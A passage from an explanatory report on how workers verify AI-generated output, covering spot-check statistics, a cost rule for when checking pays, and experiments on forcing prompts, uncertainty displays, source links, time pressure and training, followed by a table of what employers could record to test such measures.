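| 20 | 55% | 64% | 10 |
| 40 | 76% | 57% | 20 |
| 80 | 88% | 53% | 40 |

Passing the check raises the chance that the longest document is sound from 50 to only 53 per cent. The reviewer would have to check half of the claims to reach 80 per cent, whatever the document's length. Spot checks work much better when errors are common. If a fifth of the 80 claims were false, five random checks would find at least one about two thirds of the time. Spot checks are therefore useful for rejecting a bad document or estimating an error rate over many documents, but not for certifying that one long document is free of errors.

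The confidence a reviewer needs depends on the stakes. In the same model, using a document is worthwhile only if its chance of being sound is at least *L* / (*V* + *L*), where *V* is the value of a sound document and *L* here is the loss from a bad one. If a sound document is worth £100 and a bad one loses £2,000, that chance must be at least about 95 per cent. These calculations assume the reviewer judges every sampled claim correctly and all claims matter equally. In practice, the reviewer should first check the claims that would do the most damage if wrong, then sample the rest.

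A simulation of errors in SNAP, the US food-assistance programme, supports combining AI flags with ordinary reviews. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) compared reviewing only the cases AI flagged with also doing ordinary reviews of unflagged cases. When the AI flagged 60 per cent of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions met their target by reviewing flagged cases alone, and 25 met it with both kinds of review.

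### When checking costs too much

Some people told Kelley and colleagues that they don't check because they use AI to be quick. But a thorough check can still leave most of the time saved. Lijo imagines two analysts using AI to write a brief that takes 90 minutes by hand. One reads the draft, likes it and finishes in 6 minutes. The other compares it with the company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes, which still saves 56. The quicker analyst saves more time overall only if the two errors take less than 28 minutes to deal with later.

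For some tasks, a full check would take as long as the task. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), on public defenders, gives the example of AI that searches video evidence. To verify that it missed nothing, a lawyer would have to watch hours of footage, which would defeat the purpose of using the AI. Watching only the clips the AI picked out would reveal false alarms but not missed evidence. She could also watch a random sample of the rest, but it would probably miss a single decisive moment.

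Checking time also limits how much a better model can help. Lijo calculates that if an expert reviewed every output on GDPval, the set of professional tasks described earlier, GPT-5 could make the work at most 3.6 times faster, even if every output were perfect. Longer output takes longer to check, but it costs little to produce. In *VEX-Bench* (2026), AI models wrote misinformation and an AI agent fact-checked it. The cheapest models wrote an article for about 0.1 cents, while checking it cost more than 20 cents. A worker can often save more time by asking for ten claims instead of eighty than by checking the eighty faster.

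The rule also shows when to stop checking. A check that finds 80 per cent of errors reduces the chance that the analyst's summary contains one from 5 to 1 per cent. A second, equally good check would cost another £20 but save only £16 on average, or about £6 after false corrections. It would probably save even less, since she is likely to overlook the same things twice. If an error would cost £20,000 instead of £2,000, a second check would be worth paying for, preferably by someone else.

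## How tools and workplaces can prompt better checking

The cost rule helps only workers who stop to apply it. To encourage this, Lee and colleagues suggest that AI tools could give feedback on when their output is reliable, prompt users to think critically and help them compare claims with authoritative sources, while employers could build workers' expertise. Prompts could appear automatically when a user seems likely to skip a check, or only when the user asks for them. They also suggest presenting these features as a way to develop professional skills, because some participants didn't see critical thinking as part of their job.

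The survey tested none of these proposals. Experiments have tested versions of the three proposals for tools, with mixed results. The closest evidence on expertise comes from studies of learning, which measured test scores rather than whether people checked AI output.

### Making people think before they accept

A *cognitive forcing function* is a design feature that interrupts a person's first reaction and makes them think before continuing. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation. Examples include checklists and a rule that a doctor must consider an alternative diagnosis before accepting the obvious one. An AI tool can do something similar by making the user wait for an answer.

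Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested forcing functions on 199 adults in the United States, who made decisions with recommendations from a non-generative AI. People given a forcing function accepted fewer wrong recommendations than people who only saw an explanation with each recommendation, but they liked the system less. Users will probably switch off a feature they dislike when they can. The benefit was greatest for people who enjoy demanding thought, so the workers most likely to skip a check may gain least from being made to pause.

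### Questioning an AI's plan

Before producing a draft, many AI tools now show a plan of the steps they will take. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether forcing functions help people judge these plans. Their 214 online participants, in Britain and the United States, reviewed AI work on five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article and reorganising the minutes of a council meeting. GPT-4o had written the plans and drafts in advance, so everyone saw the same ones. In three of the tasks, the plan contained a deliberate flaw (a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps) that carried over into the draft.

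Participants rated how ready the work was to use, responded to their group's prompt, rated the work again and wrote feedback on it. The groups differed only in the prompt:

- **No prompt** (60 people): they clicked a button to proceed.
- **Assumptions** (45): they chose a step in the plan and identified what the AI had assumed.
- **What-if** (50): they chose the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
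- **Both** (59): they answered the assumptions prompt and then the what-if prompt.

Ghosh and colleagues judged overreliance and underreliance from the written feedback.

| Outcome | Order of the groups | Assumptions compared with no prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their readiness rating | Assumptions most often, no prompt least | Significant (p = 0.03), but not after adjusting for individual differences |
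| Overreliance | What-if highest, assumptions lowest | Not significant |
| Underreliance | No prompt highest, assumptions lowest | Not significant |
| Perceived critical thinking | No prompt lowest, the others similar | No significant difference between any groups |

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions prompt reduced overreliance most effectively, but the only significant difference in overreliance was between the assumptions and what-if prompts (p = 0.008). The results are inconclusive on whether using a prompt reduces overreliance compared with using none, which is what an employer needs to know when deciding whether to add one.

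The effect on trust is also unclear. Ghosh and colleagues took a changed readiness rating as a sign that the participant had reconsidered how much to trust the AI. But they counted changes in either direction, so a participant who became too trusting counted the same as one who spotted a flaw.

A further analysis, adjusted for the tasks and for participants' traits, seems to contradict the main one. It reports accuracy of 33 per cent with the assumptions prompt and 52 per cent with no prompt, although the assumptions group had the highest unadjusted accuracy. The most likely explanation is that the adjusted model predicted wrong judgements instead of right ones. Compared with the unadjusted results, it reverses the order of all four groups and shows people as more accurate on the flawed tasks than on the sound ones, instead of less. If so, the adjusted figures should be 67 and 48 per cent,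 which would favour the assumptions prompt. The analysis also gives two very different p-values for this comparison, 0.002 and 0.33, so it needs rechecking before anyone relies on it.

Ghosh and colleagues also interviewed 12 other people as they tried the tasks with and without prompts. Both prompts often led people to return to the source material, including some who had barely looked at it. One participant had skimmed a draft and didn't know where to start checking. After reading the prompt about assumptions, they noticed that a step relied on information the task had not supplied. Most people are probably more diligent with a researcher watching, but employers would want this kind of checking.

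The analyst can use the assumptions prompt without special software. If she asks what the chatbot assumed about the purpose of her summary, she may notice that it lacked information on which two points the meeting was about.

### Showing how certain the AI is

A tool can also display how certain the AI is, to change the user's confidence in AI. Ideally, the display would make people doubt wrong answers but not right ones, whereas a general warning may make them doubt both.

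Suppose 90 of 100 AI summaries are right, and an analyst accepts 90 per cent of the right ones and 60 per cent of the wrong ones. After a warning, both rates drop by 20 percentage points. She now accepts 4 bad summaries instead of 6, but rejects 27 good ones instead of 9. Measuring only overreliance would make the warning look successful because it would miss the increase in good summaries rejected.

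Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, separately measured how people responded to right and wrong answers. They gave 192 US graduates, none in medical jobs, eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no information about uncertainty. Each of the others saw either a bar showing the AI's uncertainty about the whole answer, a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer with a score for each, or shading on individual words that was darker where the AI was less certain.

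| Display | Accepted a wrong answer | Rejected a right answer | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 17% | 66% |
| Bar for the whole answer | 55% | 23% | 62% |
| Diagram of arguments | 52% | 18% | 65% |
| Shaded words | 57% | 11% | 65% |

None of the displays made people more accurate. Shading words significantly increased agreement with the AI, from 67 to 73 per cent overall. The increase was similar for right and wrong answers, so the shading seems to have reduced underreliance but increased overreliance. Perhaps people assumed the unshaded words were safe to trust.

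Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong. If only one answer in ten had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, shading would have raised the share of correct final answers from about 79 to 84 per cent, while the bar would have lowered it to about 73 per cent.

The displays may have failed to help partly because the AI's uncertainty scores were poor. Language models are often overconfident, and Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately did not select answers with accurate scores. A newer model with better scores might produce a better result. Wording can also matter. Villavicencio and colleagues cite work by Kim and colleagues in which "I'm not sure, but" reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) also notes that some kinds of uncertainty information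 have helped and others have not.

The displays also lowered participants' confidence in their own final answers, from 4.25 out of 5 with no display to 4.09 with the bar and 3.96 with the diagram. They were meant to change confidence in the AI's answers, but that was about the same in every group.

Participants could check an answer by opening its links or searching the web, and software logged both. The diagram reduced both kinds of checking. People who saw it clicked links on 32 per cent of questions and searched on 25 per cent, compared with 56 and 34 per cent for people with no display. The published link figures are inconsistent, so the size of that drop is less certain than the drop itself. One participant saw no need to verify because the AI tool had already summarised the key information.

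Less checking may have been partly reasonable here. People with the diagram searched on 34 per cent of the questions the AI got wrong but only 16 per cent of those it got right. Among people without a display, the difference was not significant. The diagram may have helped people save their searches for doubtful answers, but they didn't get more answers right.

### Links to sources

Source links are meant to make checking easier. If the analyst can click from the 12 per cent figure to the right table in the report, she no longer has to search 40 pages for it.

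*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) summarises experiments suggesting that access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, but that citations can raise trust even when the source gives the claim little support. Readers can't tell whether a source supports a claim unless they open the link.

Hardly anyone opened links in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, but in the medical experiment, people who saw no uncertainty display clicked links on more than half of the questions. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the medical subject and the prominent position of the checking tools encouraged verification. Some participants realised that the AI had made a mistake when they found broken or irrelevant links.

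A tool could show the relevant passage next to the claim, so the reader sees the evidence without clicking. An employer should test this before relying on it, since people may find the passage reassuring without reading it.

### Time, and when to open the chatbot

Some workers in the 2025 survey said they lacked the time to think critically. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Mina Lee (not the Lee of the survey) tested in 2026 how time affects people's reasoning with AI. Their 393 participants played city councillors deciding whether to accept a company's proposal for dealing with water contamination it had caused. Each wrote an essay based on seven documents, some of them irrelevant or untrustworthy.

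Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay. They could use a GPT-4o chatbot throughout, only in the first third of the time, only in the last third, or not at all. Essays earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each judgement of a source's trustworthiness, and lost points for fabrications, repetition and writing errors.

With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start scored higher, averaging 3.80 with early access and 3.49 with continuous access, compared with 2.75 without the chatbot. With 30 minutes, people who began on their own tended to write better essays. The extra 20 minutes helped them a lot but made only a modest difference to people who had started with the chatbot. People who started with the chatbot also remembered less of the documents than people who never had it. Among people with 30 minutes, those who got the chatbot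 late made about as many arguments as those without it, and their essays were less one-sided.

Giving staff more time may therefore achieve little if they open the chatbot first. The analyst could list the report's main points herself before asking for a summary if she had an afternoon, but doing so with only ten minutes would probably make her work worse. Riva and colleagues similarly recommend that people first try a task without AI where they are still building competence, and warn that in other cases this rule may only slow them down.

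The experiment measured reasoning, not whether people caught AI errors. When Zhi and colleagues tested the chatbot, they never saw it misrepresent a document, so participants probably had few errors to catch. More time should make checking easier, but this experiment can't show by how much.

### Training, accountability and reviewers

Lee and colleagues recommend training workers to verify information, fit AI output into their work and guide the AI, while keeping up their basic skills in research and problem solving. Zhi and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people trained in critical thinking consistently outperformed untrained people on essay tests like theirs. This suggests training could help, though a worker who does well on a test may not apply the same skills to a chatbot's summary on a busy day.

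Using AI during training can interfere with learning. Riva and colleagues review an experiment in which Bastani and colleagues gave nearly 1,000 high-school students different ways to practise mathematics. Unrestricted access to GPT-4 raised practice grades by 48 per cent, but students who had it then did 17 per cent worse than the control group in an exam without AI. A version that gave hints instead of solutions largely avoided this loss. A trainee analyst might likewise learn more from a tool that prompts her to decide which complaints matter most than from one that gives her a finished summary.

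Accountability works partly through what people stand to gain or lose, as with the pharmacist in the survey who expected a reviewer to read her records. Riva and colleagues also describe an experiment by Jo and Raghavan in which writers copied fewer AI suggestions word for word when originality was rewarded. This suggests that rewards can change how people use AI output, although people who copy less don't necessarily check more. If an employer rewards only speed, workers are likely to check less.

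Riva and colleagues suggest that reviewers ask workers which alternatives they rejected and how they changed the AI's proposals. They present this as an idea to test and warn against turning it into surveillance. Workers might also make pointless changes so that they have something to report. It may be better to ask which claims they checked and against what, since "I checked the figures and changed nothing" can be a good answer.

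Appointing a reviewer doesn't guarantee a better result either. Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments, mostly with non-generative AI, and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, and combining the two tended to help when people were better than the AI. A reviewer should therefore be good at the specific task she is reviewing. If the analyst checks less because she knows a colleague will look at the summary, that also reduces the benefit of a second check.

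### The case against simply raising self-confidence

Reassuring staff about their abilities could make them reject good advice, as some self-confident people probably did in the event-planning experiments by Colombatto and colleagues. A manager might try it because of the positive link between self-confidence and critical thinking in the survey.

It could also give them false assurance. One participant in the medical experiment reported verifying information carefully and being very confident in their final answers, but got only half of them right, the score expected from guessing on questions with two possible answers. Zhi and colleagues found that people's ratings of their own critical thinking barely differed between groups whose essays differed considerably. If self-ratings can fail to reflect real changes in performance, raising them is a poor goal.

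Building expertise, as Lee and colleagues propose, is more sensible than reassurance. An employer can train the expertise and leave confidence to follow.

Improving analysts' ability to find errors could help more than raising their self-confidence, even if confidence does increase checking. Suppose the survey's coefficient is causal and applies to checking, so that one more point of self-confidence raises the share of summaries an analyst checks from 59 to 65 per cent. If she finds 30 per cent of the errors in the summaries she checks, she would go from catching 18 per cent of all errors to catching 20 per cent. If a course on complaints data instead raised the share she finds to 50 per cent, and she still checked 59 per cent of summaries, she would catch 30 per cent of all errors.

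Expertise takes longer to build than confidence, and no worker can become an expert in everything she asks a chatbot about, so some output will still need an outside check.

### What a workplace should record

Satisfaction surveys are a poor way to choose between these measures. The forcing functions in the 2021 experiment worked, but people liked them less. In the experiment on AI plans, people rated the double prompt as more helpful than either prompt alone, but it did not significantly reduce overreliance. Employers should therefore record what people do separately from what they think of the tool.

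| Measure | What it should change | Sign of failure | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forcing prompt | Confidence in AI, by making people reconsider it | People click through or give the same reply every time | Errors missed, sound work rejected, time spent on the prompt |
| Uncertainty display | Confidence in AI | People accept more, or fewer, right and wrong outputs alike | Acceptance of right and of wrong outputs |
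| Source links | Cost of checking | Acceptance rises but few people open the links | Links opened, and whether the sources support the claims |
| Time for checking | Cost of checking | People use the time to produce more | Time spent checking, errors found later |
| First attempt without AI | Confidence in evaluation | Work takes longer but people notice no more omissions | Extra time, important points missing from the AI's version |
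| Training in the subject | Ability to find errors, then self-confidence | Confidence rises but people find no more errors | Errors found in similar tests before and after |
| Accountability or a named reviewer | The worker's own loss from a mistake, or the chance that someone finds it | The worker checks less, or the reviewer approves everything | Who found each error, and at what stage |

An employer could test a measure by switching it on for a random half of tasks and including some outputs with known errors. Staff should know that this happens, and someone must remove any remaining errors before the work leaves the office. The test should also include outputs known to be right, because otherwise a measure that makes people reject everything would look perfect.

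An employer needs a fair number of cases to detect even a large improvement. If staff normally accept 40 per cent of flawed outputs and the measure halves that rate, the employer needs about 80 flawed outputs with the measure and 80 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a drop from 40 to 30 per cent would take about 360 of each. A small team could pool its results with other teams that do similar work, or try only measures that take so little time and money that they can be kept without proof.
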